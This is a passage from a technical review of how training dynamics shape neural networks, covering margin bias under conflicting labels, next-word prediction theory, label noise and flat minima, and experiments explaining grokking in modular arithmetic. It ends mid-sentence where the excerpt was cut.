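The dataset splits into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive score without giving any other example a negative one. Among the remaining examples, every weight vector that gets one right gets another wrong. The loss on these conflicting examples has a minimum at a finite vector $\bar v$. In the directions perpendicular to all of them, the weights can grow without changing this loss, and they grow towards the maximum-margin direction $\bar u$ of the separable part. Gradient descent thus ends up following the line $\bar v+r\bar u$, with $r$ increasing forever.

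Suppose a dataset has ten examples with input $(1,0)$, seven labelled positive and three negative, and an eleventh with input $(1,1)$ and a positive label. The scores of the first ten depend only on $w_1$, and their labels conflict. The eleventh has the score $w_1+w_2$, so at first it pushes both weights up. But $w_2$ can keep growing without affecting the other ten. Once $w_2$ is large, the eleventh example has almost no gradient, and $w_1$ settles at 0.847, the value it would reach without that example.

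The finite part also settles much sooner than the direction. With step sizes that shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, Ji and Telgarsky's bound on its squared error falls as $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors, while their bound for the direction falls only as $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. In the long run the weight vector points almost entirely along $\bar u$, but the predictions on the conflicting examples depend only on $\bar v$.

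### Next-word prediction with fixed embeddings

Thrampoulidis extended this result to next-word prediction, where there are many classes and each context has its own distribution over them. The analysis starts from the table described earlier, which lists each distinct context $j$ in the training text once, with the share $p_j(z)$ of its occurrences that are followed by word $z$. The *support set* $S_j$ contains the words that follow context $j$ at least once.

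The model represents each context $j$ by a fixed vector $h_j$, its embedding. Training changes only the decoder, a matrix $W$ with one row $W_z$ for each word $z$. The score of word $z$ in context $j$ is $W_z\cdot h_j$. The loss would reach the empirical floor only if the predicted probabilities equaled the shares in the table. This condition sets different requirements for words inside and outside the support set.

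Under softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For any two words $z$ and $z'$ in the support set, the decoder must therefore satisfy

$$(W_z-W_{z'})\cdot h_j=\ln\frac{p_j(z)}{p_j(z')} .$$

The training data are *compatible* if a single matrix satisfies all these equations, for every context at once.

Words outside the support set should have probability zero, which softmax approaches only as their scores fall infinitely far behind. The data are *separable* if there is a matrix $D$ with

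$$(D_z-D_{z'})\cdot h_j=0,\qquad (D_z-D_v)\cdot h_j\ge 1$$

for all $z,z'$ in $S_j$ and all $v$ outside it. Adding a large multiple of $D$ to a compatible $W$ leaves the ratios between possible words unchanged and drives the probability of every other word towards zero. If both conditions hold, the loss can therefore come as close to the empirical floor as one likes, although no finite matrix reaches it (as long as some word never follows some context).

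Many matrices $D$ usually meet the separability condition, so the choice among them depends on the optimizer. Let $\mathcal F^\perp$ be the set of matrices that give equal scores to all possible words in every context, and let $\mathcal F$ be the set of matrices perpendicular to these. Thrampoulidis proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size has two limits:

- The part of $W$ in $\mathcal F$ converges to a finite matrix $W^*$, the only compatible matrix in $\mathcal F$.
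- The part in $\mathcal F^\perp$ grows without limit, and its direction converges to that of $\hat D$, the smallest matrix that meets the separability condition.

Because $\hat D$ is the smallest such matrix, it has the largest margin between possible and impossible words at a fixed norm. It depends on which words follow each context; how often they do so affects only $W^*$.

In a synthetic test with 50 contexts, a ten-word vocabulary and six possible words per context, Thrampoulidis observed both limits. The loss approached its floor of 1.445 nats while the norm kept growing. Adam behaved the same way and converged faster. This is slightly surprising because Soudry and colleagues stress that Adam's bias differs from gradient descent's, but one small experiment doesn't settle the question.

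### One context and five words

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "doctor", "lawyer", "and", "run" and "blue". The training text has a single context, "she works as a", followed by "doctor" seven times and "lawyer" three times. If the embedding has length 1, the decoder amounts to a list of five scores.

Compatibility requires the score of "doctor" to exceed that of "lawyer" by $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.847. The finite part is therefore $(0.424,-0.424,0,0,0)$. Separability requires equal scores for the two professions and a lead of at least 1 over the other words. If the professions score $s$ and the others $s-1$, the squared norm is $2s^2+3(s-1)^2$, which is smallest at $s=0.6$. The margin direction is therefore $(0.6,0.6,-0.4,-0.4,-0.4)$, and the scores late in training are

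$$(0.424,-0.424,0,0,0)+R\,(0.6,0.6,-0.4,-0.4,-0.4),$$

where $R$ is the average lead of the two professions over the other words.

| $R$ | P("doctor") | P("lawyer") | P(each other word) | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295 | 0.126 | 0.193 | 1.476 |
| 5 | 0.694 | 0.297 | 0.003 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.69996 | 0.29998 | 0.00002 | 0.6109 |
| Limit | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6109 |

Starting from the finite part, continuous-time gradient descent takes roughly 130 units of time to bring $R$ to 5 and roughly 19,000 to bring it to 10. The loss barely changes over most of that time.

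Weight decay affects the two parts just as it affects the one-number model. With the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|^2$, the lead $R$ stops growing at about 7.35 for $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and 9.41 for $\lambda=10^{-5}$, while the gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" stays within 0.001 of 0.847 for both. So within one context, the regularizer determines how low the probability of the impossible words gets, but the split among the possible words still comes from the data.

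If "doctor" were the only word that ever followed, there would be no pair of possible words to compare, so $\mathcal F$ would contain only the zero matrix and the finite part would vanish. The margin direction would be $(0.8,-0.2,-0.2,-0.2,-0.2)$, and all five scores would diverge while the loss fell to zero. Deterministic labels are a special case of the theorem, in which the margin bias acts on every score difference between the right answer and the others. When the answer is uncertain, the bias still acts, but only on the score differences between possible and impossible words.

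The theorem has little bearing on mechanisms in the sense used here, because it covers a linear decoder on top of fixed embeddings, while the computation that matters in modular addition produces the embeddings. The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. Thrampoulidis shows that they hold when the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but a language model has far more contexts than embedding dimensions. Training the earlier layers as well could make up for this, but then the problem is no longer convex and the proof doesn't apply.

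The limits also apply only as training time goes to infinity. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) points out that maximum-margin behaviour can take a while to appear under logistic loss. It describes a dataset whose rare examples have a much smaller margin than the common ones. Early in training, the error bound depends on the large margin of the common examples. The rare examples matter only later, although they eventually determine the maximum-margin direction. This delay could matter for text, which has many rare contexts.

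### Whether contexts in text really recur

The finite part exists only if some contexts appear more than once, with different continuations. Thrampoulidis does not count how often this happens, and long contexts usually occur only once.

By a rough calculation, most passages longer than about 15 words would occur only once in a training set of ten trillion words, unless someone had copied them. Suppose each further word of a passage adds about 2 nats of uncertainty. There are then about $e^{2k}$ typical passages of $k$ words. At $k=15$ this is about ten trillion, as many as there are positions in the training set. The actual threshold may be shorter, because the opening words of a passage are harder to predict.

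Training averages the loss over all positions in a sequence, so the short contexts at the beginning still affect it, but only slightly. In a sequence of 1,000 words, 15 opening positions with an empirical entropy of 5 nats each would raise the minimum average loss by 0.075 nats.

Thrampoulidis notes that support sets generally shrink as contexts get longer. If a context occurs once, its support set has one word, and the theorem applies to it as it does to a pair of numbers in modular addition. If a model could tell all long contexts apart and train forever, the theory would predict an almost pure margin bias, however uncertain the language itself is.

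A language model usually has neither the capacity nor the training time for this. To bring the loss to zero on the imaginary training set above, it would have to store the 2 nats of each word that no rule can predict, or about 29 trillion bits in total. A model with a trillion weights would need 29 bits per weight, but a weight in the common 16-bit format holds at most 16. A model with too little capacity has to give similar contexts similar embeddings. If "she works as a" and "my sister works as a" have nearly the same embedding, different next words after them conflict almost as if the same context had appeared twice.

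With a single pass over the data, the population floor limits the running loss, even if the model has unlimited capacity and no long context recurs. An update may help the model fit the current batch slightly better, but the next batch contains different text with different continuations. The loss can reach the empirical floor only with repeated passes.

### Stopping early when labels are noisy

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple model that does have enough capacity to fit its training set and makes repeated passes over it. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and a true weight vector $w^*$ gives the probability of each label through the logistic formula. The labels are noisy, so the population floor is well above zero. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are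 training examples, so the training set is almost surely separable and its empirical floor is zero, much as in a corpus of unique contexts.

Gradient descent on such data moves towards the maximum-margin solution. Wu and colleagues proved that the loss on new data then grows to infinity, because the norm of the weights keeps growing and raises the loss on every mistake. If training stops at the right time, the loss on new data instead approaches its lowest possible value as the training set grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

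In one theorem by Wu and colleagues, the right time to stop training is when the training loss first falls to the level that $w^*$ has on the training set. On average, this level is the population floor, so training should stop at about the point where the loss falls past the population floor towards the empirical one. Nobody knows $w^*$ in practice, and Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for an ideally tuned stopping time.

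Classification accuracy can suffer too, even though it doesn't depend on the norm. Wu and colleagues studied a class of problems in which only a few directions matter and the number of dimensions is of order $n \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. They proved that every classifier that fits all the training labels in these problems has an excess error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires increasing the number of examples from $n$ to $n^4$, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. Other researchers have found high-dimensional problems in which the maximum-margin classifier does well despite noisy labels, so accuracy doesn't always suffer. The unbounded loss, by contrast, occurs throughout the noisy setting that Wu and colleagues study.

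Early stopping also resembles weight decay. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, with step size $\eta$, to the exact minimizer of the loss plus an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, the two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their norms is between 0.585 and 3.415. So a short run behaves somewhat like training with a strong penalty.

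For noisy labels, these results contradict the advice Soudry and colleagues drew from separable data, to keep training after the training error reaches zero. A larger margin is valuable when the labels follow a rule the model can represent, but if some labels are wrong by chance, the margin has to account for those too.

### Persistent gradient noise and flat solutions

When random labels keep the loss above zero, gradient noise keeps moving the weights. With clean labels, this noise eventually disappears. In the one-number model with a 70/30 label redrawn at each step, the gradient at $w=0.847$ is −0.3 for a positive label and +0.7 for a negative one. The average gradient is zero, but its variance stays at 0.21 however long training continues. With a deterministic label, the gradient at $w=7.23$ is about −0.0007 at every step and vanishes as $w$ grows. Fixed label errors also stop producing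 gradient noise once a network has memorized them.

In a model with more weights than it needs, this persistent noise can cause a systematic drift. Consider a model whose output is the product $uv$, with a single training example whose target is 1. Every pair with $uv=1$ fits, including $(1,1)$ and $(4,\tfrac14)$. At each step, add fresh noise to the target and let $r$ be the noisy target minus the output. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\tfrac12r^2$ changes $u$ to $u+\eta rv$ and $v$ to $v+\eta ru$. Squaring and subtracting gives

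$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

Without noise, $r$ is zero at any solution, so weights at $(4,\tfrac14)$ stay there. With noise, $r$ keeps fluctuating, and every small step reduces the imbalance between $u^2$ and $v^2$. If $\eta=0.01$ and the noise is ±0.5, the imbalance halves in a little under 28,000 steps. The weights drift towards $(1,1)$ or its mirror image and then fluctuate around it.

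Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared error. They considered any model $h(x,\theta)$ with weights $\theta$ and bounded derivatives up to third order. With fresh label noise at each step, a solution with zero error on the clean labels attracts nearby weights if and only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of

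$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\|^2 .$$

This quantity measures how strongly the outputs on the training examples react to small changes in the weights. At a zero-error solution it is proportional to the total curvature of the loss, so the noise biases training toward flat solutions. In the product model it equals $u^2+v^2$, the squared norm, so flatter solutions also have smaller norm, though this need not hold in general.

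They also roughly coincide in one of the experiments by Blanc and colleagues. The task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, using a factorized model. Training error fell quickly towards zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but also went to zero with it, though much later, after a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Weight decay had a similar effect in the matrix experiment by Boursier and colleagues. So a delayed improvement after the training data are fitted doesn't require weight decay or a loss on the observed labels that approaches zero.

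Blanc and colleagues also note that adding $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ to each label at random is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few randomly chosen examples per step, on a dataset that contains both versions of every example. No model can fit both versions. They hope that a similar bias appears whenever data are hard to fit and updates stay large for long enough. Training on text in a single pass seems to meet these conditions, but this is a conjecture.

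Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the theory to larger learning rates and longer distances. For squared error, they showed that training with label noise reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point of

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}\,R(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean labels, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $B$ is the number of examples per step. For small learning rates, $R$ is a quarter of the total curvature of $L$. A larger learning rate strengthens the preference for flatness and also penalizes the sharpest directions disproportionately.

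Damian and colleagues experimented with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but generalized poorly, with test accuracies of 76% and 48%, and continued training while randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2 at each step. The 76% network's test accuracy rose to the level reached by ordinary stochastic gradient descent from a random start, and the 48% network's came within one percentage point of that level. Test accuracy rose as the curvature fell, but this correlation alone isn't enough to conclude that flatness caused the improvement.

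The proofs do not cover the ten-class cross-entropy used in these experiments. Damian and colleagues treat squared error and also two-class problems in which every label flips with the same probability $p$, under losses that include the logistic loss. Their formulas give an optimal score of $\ln((1-p)/p)$ and a noise variance of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.3$ these equal 0.847 and 0.21, the values in the one-number model. Next-word prediction has many classes, and its uncertainty varies with the context. The noise is small when the context almost determines the next word and large when many words are plausible, so the resulting drift need not favour the same kind of flatness. Damian and colleagues also show that with general noise the drift need not reduce any fixed quantity, and they give an example in which stochastic gradient descent cycles forever.

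A later theorem by Liu and others, who compared language models at equal pre-training loss, concerns flatness in language modelling. Thrampoulidis objects that the theorem relies on a result for regression with a single numerical output and therefore does not apply to cross-entropy.

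## Experiments with deterministic labels, and the test of norm reduction as the cause

The best-known example of grokking was trained without weight decay, although most explanations of grokking rely on it. Power and colleagues trained most of their networks with a weight decay of 1, but for the run on division modulo 97 they used Adam without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Held-out accuracy in that run took nearly a million steps to catch up with training accuracy. There was very little sign of generalization in the first 100,000 steps, and the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

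Weight decay had a very large effect in their other experiments, though. The clearest comparison used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each input was a pair of rearrangements and the answer was the result of applying both, which gives a table of 14,400 entries. Power and colleagues ran many variants of the training procedure for 100,000 steps each and measured how much of the table each variant needed to generalize. Every variant fitted the training entries within 10,000 steps. Training with weight decay needed less than half as much data as most of the alternatives, which included adding noise to the weights, different learning rates and dropout (switching off random units during training).

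Weight decay towards the initial weights instead of towards zero also helped, but less. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay. When trained on enough of the table, some networks generalized without weight decay or added noise.

The delay also depended strongly on the amount of training data. When the training set was 25–30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times as long.

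### The computation that the networks learn

Power and colleagues had noticed that networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, more clearly so with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the circles are for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,830 pairs, with a weight decay of 1. For a whole number $k$, write $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The network then computes $a+b$ in three steps:

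1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $\omega_k a$ and $\omega_k b$.
2. The middle layers multiply these to get $\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_k a\cos\omega_k b-\sin\omega_k a\sin\omega_k b$ and the matching sine.
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$, and adds these scores over several values of $k$.

Each cosine peaks at the correct answer, where $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113. A single cosine of height 1 would be enough to rank the correct answer first, but only narrowly, with a score of 1 against 0.9985 for the best wrong answer. The network used five frequencies, $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their cosines add up at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere, so if each has height 1, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.59.

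Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by editing the network. The five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its scores. When they replaced the scores with the best fit by these cosines, test loss fell from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 4.7·10⁻⁸ nats, so the discarded part of the scores had been slightly harmful. When they removed the directions that carried the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four other runs from different random starts learned the same computation with three or four frequencies each, which differed from run to run.

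### What forms before the jump, and what cleanup adds

Nanda and colleagues defined two *progress measures* to follow the computation during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when they keep only the parts of the scores that belong to the five frequencies (plus a constant). *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when they delete those parts. If a network has only memorized, the deletion should raise its loss only slightly, because a lookup table isn't concentrated at a few frequencies.

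During the long period between memorization and the jump in test accuracy, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network's outputs on the training pairs depended less and less on memorization and more and more on the waves at five frequencies. Deleting everything except those frequencies at this stage would already have raised the network's accuracy on held-out pairs.

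Nanda and colleagues call the last phase, in which the network loses its memorized answers, *cleanup*. This phase also changed the waves somewhat. The weights became much more sharply concentrated on a few frequencies, so some of the computation's tidiness came only with the jump.

The timeline alone doesn't show whether the computation needs the long flat stretch. Varying the data and the regularizer gives a better idea.

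| Training setup (addition modulo 113, one layer) | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% of the table | No generalization within 40,000 epochs |
| 30–50% of the table | Delayed generalization |
| 60% or more of the table | Immediate generalization, same trigonometric computation |
| 30%, no weight decay | No generalization, and no rise in excluded loss |
| 30%, dropout of 0.2 or 0.5 instead of weight decay | Delayed generalization in all six runs |
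| 30%, penalty on the sum of absolute weights instead of weight decay | No generalization |

Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized without a long period of memorization first, and they still ended up with the trigonometric computation, so the delay is not what produces it. However, Nanda and colleagues analyzed these networks at the end of training, when most had test losses around 10⁻⁷. The waves could still have formed, or taken their final shape, at a very low loss.

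A related experiment used ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. When each batch contained newly drawn problems, so that problems almost never repeated, training and test loss fell together in a series of steps, roughly one for each digit of the answer. With only 700 training problems, the same kind of network grokked. Both cases had deterministic labels, so clean labels alone don't cause grokking, and the training set must also be small enough to memorize.

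The networks trained with dropout used five to nine frequencies, compared with two to five in the one-layer networks trained with weight decay. The dropout networks' embeddings were also spread over many more frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons: dropout rewards redundancy, and these networks may not have trained for long enough. Short training probably doesn't fully explain the spread, because two of the runs with dropout of 0.5 reached test losses below 10⁻⁸ and their embeddings were still spread out. The regularizer therefore appears to influence how many frequencies a network uses and how cleanly, but the networks still work by adding angles.

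Nanda and colleagues also report that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower. (Their appendix gives about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, which contradicts the sentence that introduces these numbers. They look swapped.)

### Circuit efficiency and networks that lose the rule

Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay favours the rule because the rule is more *efficient* than memorization, meaning that it produces large scores with a smaller weight norm. In their account, grokking occurs when a network can either memorize or use such a rule, but learns the rule more slowly. The network memorizes first, and weight decay then gradually shifts the norm from the memorized part to the rule.

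A simple version of their model shows how the two can share the work. In a network of $\kappa$ layers, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a mechanism that contributes a score $s$ needs a norm proportional to $s^{1/\kappa}$. If the rule contributes $s$ and the memorized part $1-s$, the squared norm is

$$P_{\text{rule}}^2\,s^{2/\kappa}+P_{\text{mem}}^2\,(1-s)^{2/\kappa},$$

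where each $P$ is the norm that the mechanism needs for a score of 1. Suppose memorizing takes twice the norm. With $\kappa=1$, the cheapest split gives 80% of the score to the rule. With $\kappa=3$, it gives the rule everything. Varma and colleagues prove for their own version that both kinds of outcome can occur, depending on $\kappa$.

One experiment measured efficiency in networks that relied on only one of the two mechanisms. Some had to memorize because their labels were completely random, and others had learned the trigonometric rule from large training sets. As expected, only the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores as the training set grew. Efficiency varied a lot between random initializations, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the trigonometric rule.

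There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorizing takes smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data, even though the rule still fits every remaining example. They trained networks on the full addition table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued with subsets of various sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the pairs outside the subset fell to nearly zero. The drop was sharp, and it came at the same size for all the strengths of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. They call this loss of the rule *ungrokking*.

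The theory allows a mixture near the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with middling test accuracy (83% in one example), and others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

Ungrokking is good evidence that late training selects between mechanisms, because the network starts this stage with a working rule and no errors, then replaces the rule with memorized answers. The experiment does not show how the rule forms. Varma and colleagues assume that the network learns the rule slowly, and they list the reason as an unsolved puzzle.

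### Why a large margin favours waves

A network could also add correctly without using sines and cosines. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the use of these waves from the preference for a large margin. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Each unit has a weight $u_a$ for every first number $a$, $v_b$ for every second number $b$ and $w_c$ for every answer $c$, and it adds $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the score of $c$.

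Such a unit can add angles. If its weights are cosines of frequency $\omega$ with phases $\varphi_u$, $\varphi_v$ and $\varphi_w$, expanding the square gives the product $2u_av_b$, which equals

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)+\varphi_u+\varphi_v)+\cos(\omega(a-b)+\varphi_u-\varphi_v).$$

Multiplying the first term by $w_c$ produces a cosine of $\omega(a+b-c)$, which peaks at the correct answer if $\varphi_u+\varphi_v=\varphi_w$. Units with other phases can cancel the unwanted terms.

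Morwani and colleagues proved that, for addition modulo $p$, if the network has at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units, every solution with the largest possible margin consists of units like this, each with a single frequency. The proof covers training on the complete addition table, so every solution being compared is correct on every entry. Some of these solutions do not use waves, but their margins are smaller. Morwani and colleagues connect this result to training by citing an older theorem, which shows that as weight decay goes to zero, the margin at the global minimum of cross-entropy plus the penalty approaches the largest possible margin.

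The solution in the theorem also uses every frequency. Modulo 113 there are 56 of them, and Nanda and colleagues found five. Part of the difference probably comes from the way Morwani and colleagues measure the norm, which is to add up the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. Since a unit's output also grows with the cube of its weights, a fixed norm allows a fixed total height of waves, however many frequencies share it. With 56 equal waves, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −½, a lead of 1.01 per wave. The five frequencies of Nanda's network give a lead of only 0.48 per wave, so using all 56 gives a larger lead for the same norm.

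The ordinary norm adds squares instead, so spreading the same height over many units requires a larger norm. If every frequency uses the same number of equally large units, the lead at fixed norm is proportional to the lead per wave divided by the square root of the number of frequencies. That gives 0.22 for the five frequencies and 0.13 for all 56. This is a rough calculation for a simpler network than Nanda's transformer, but it suggests that a margin bias is compatible with a network using only a handful of frequencies.

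In experiments on addition modulo 71, gradient descent with a small penalty reached the margin that Morwani and colleagues had predicted, and a ReLU network with an ordinary weight penalty also learned waves. Their result is a strong argument that the bias near zero loss is sufficient to explain the trigonometric form. But it describes only the end point of training, and a network might have learned its waves much earlier for some other reason.

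### Waves in the first steps of training

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give such a reason in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They analyze a two-layer network that starts with very small weights, so its initial scores are all close to zero and its initial loss is close to that of a uniform guess. The first updates depend on simple statistics of the training data, above all on how often each second number occurs with each answer when the first number is fixed.

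In a complete table of modular addition, fixing the first number at $x$ makes the answer equal to the second number shifted by $x$. A shift changes only the phase of a wave, not its shape. Different frequencies therefore don't mix in the leading part of the updates. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ now stand for the complex numbers that record the strength and phase of one frequency in a unit's three sets of weights. They follow

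$$\dot u=C\,\bar v\,w-\lambda u,\qquad \dot v=C\,\bar u\,w-\lambda v,\qquad \dot w=C\,u\,v-\lambda w,$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and a bar marks the complex conjugate.

If all three are real and equal to some positive $x$, this becomes $\dot x=Cx^2-\lambda x$. A wave that starts below $\lambda/C$ dies out, and one that starts above it grows faster and faster. With $C=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the threshold is 0.1, so a wave that starts at 0.08 dies out. A wave that starts at 0.2 becomes infinite at about $t=6.9$ in this approximation, when another that started at 0.12 has only reached 0.15. Small differences in the random initial weights therefore determine which frequency takes over a unit. Wang and colleagues also show that the phases of a growing wave approach $\varphi_u+\varphi_v=\varphi_w$, the condition that makes the unit add correctly.

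Wang and colleagues credit a paper by He and others, also from 2026, with explaining the competition between frequencies and the alignment of phases. They say that He and others start by splitting the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right description. Wang and colleagues instead obtain the waves from the training data.

The experiments used 80% of the addition table, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. Under weight decay, most units shrank towards zero. Each of the few that grew had weights concentrated on one frequency, and their growth came almost entirely from the correctly labelled pairs. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label and failed on the held-out pairs.

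The theory is probably the best argument for the weak form among these studies, because the waves gain their advantage at the start, long before the loss is near zero. But the approximation holds only while the weights are small, and the run without weight decay shows that an early advantage doesn't guarantee generalization. Weight decay seems to help filter units early on and remove memorized answers later. Wang and colleagues overstate its role, however, when they say that it "proved essential" in the work of Power and colleagues, whose longest run didn't use it.

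### Setting the norm directly

The weight norm falls during grokking in many experiments. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tested whether this fall causes grokking. They rescaled the weights to a chosen norm after every training step and compared the losses that networks reached at different norms.

In a small regression task, training loss was high at small weight norms and stayed near zero from roughly the usual initial norm upwards. Test loss was lowest near the usual initial norm and rose on both sides. Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to this mismatch between training and test loss. A network that starts with too large a norm quickly fits the training data at that norm, but it generalizes only after regularization shrinks its weights to the range where test loss is low.

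If weight decay of strength $\gamma$ is the only force left, the norm falls as $w_0e^{-\gamma t}$ and reaches the right value $w_c$ after a time

$$t=\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

The delay for a network that starts at twice the right norm is thus about $0.69/\gamma$. In the experiments, networks with doubled initial weights never generalized without weight decay. With weight decay, they generalized after a delay inversely proportional to its strength. Networks with halved initial weights generalized quickly with or without weight decay.

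Liu and colleagues also produced grokking where it normally doesn't occur. They trained a network with enlarged initial weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the images. On an algorithmic task, they nearly eliminated the delay by holding the weight norm at a small value during training.

Networks trained on arithmetic grok even with ordinary initial weights, which needs a further explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that memorizing drives the weight norm far above its initial value, and that the norm later falls below that value when the network generalizes. They attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. The rest of the network has to distinguish on the order of $p$ cases if the representation is orderly, but on the order of $p^2$ if it is random, so a norm that suits a random representation is too large for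 an orderly one. Varma and colleagues agree that large initial weights can cause grokking on other data, but expect that something else slows the learning of the rule in arithmetic tasks.

These experiments show that controlling the norm can create or remove the delay, but not that the norm acts by itself. Keeping the weights small also limits how large the scores can become, and it forces the network to change its features to fit the data, much as in the sharp transition of Lyu, Jin and colleagues. Either effect could explain the change in the delay.

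One of Liu and colleagues' own results fits the theory less well. They trained a network to predict a property of molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size and no weight decay, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. They take this as a sign of implicit regularization.

### Learning features late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without giving the norm a central role. A network in the *lazy* regime stays close to the kernel predictor described earlier, while a network in the *rich* regime learns new features. They argue that grokking arises when a network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task poorly, and the training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually but too small for it to do so immediately. The network first fits the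 training data with its initial features and learns better ones later.

If this is right, a network that starts in the rich regime should not show the delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in various settings. The methods it lists include smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger target values. Of these three, only smaller initial weights reduce the weight norm. The other two change how far the network has to move to fit the data, which supports the idea that the norm matters through its effect on feature learning.

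*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports that Kumar and colleagues also found grokking without an explicit penalty. Boursier and colleagues note, however, that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay, and suggest that weight decay triggers or speeds up the change from lazy to rich learning.

Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression, where feature learning can't explain it because the features never change. Their model had one useful input, with an initial weight of 0.0005, and three misleading ones, each with an initial weight of 0.9. It fitted its two training examples early, but validation accuracy caught up only after about 2,000 epochs. Without weight decay, it didn't grok. The setup is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it shows that delayed generalization can come from weight decay alone. The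 three-weight model described earlier works the same way.

So grokking probably has several causes, and a result from one setting doesn't rule out an explanation for another. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the correlation between norm and grokking is widely observed but that the causal relationship is unclear. It also mentions experiments in which changes in generalization coincided with rapid *increases* in the norm.

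### Rounding errors and a rising norm

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that norm reduction is a necessary cause of grokking.

To compute a probability, softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores. Computers usually store numbers in single precision, with 24 binary digits, so adding a number smaller than about 1.2·10⁻⁷ to 1 still gives 1. Once the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by about 16, the other exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct answer's score receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. It begins at a lead of about 36 in double precision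 and about 7 in half precision.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without regularization, and counted the training examples affected by collapse. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later in double precision than in single precision. When the networks were trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy had improved, even in double precision. As a check, they set the gradient on the correct answer's score to zero by hand, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

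This may explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay and Nanda and colleagues didn't. Power and colleagues trained on half of the table, and Nanda and colleagues on 30%. A smaller training set is easier to memorize, so collapse comes sooner. This explanation isn't certain, because the two groups also used different operations and batch sizes.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

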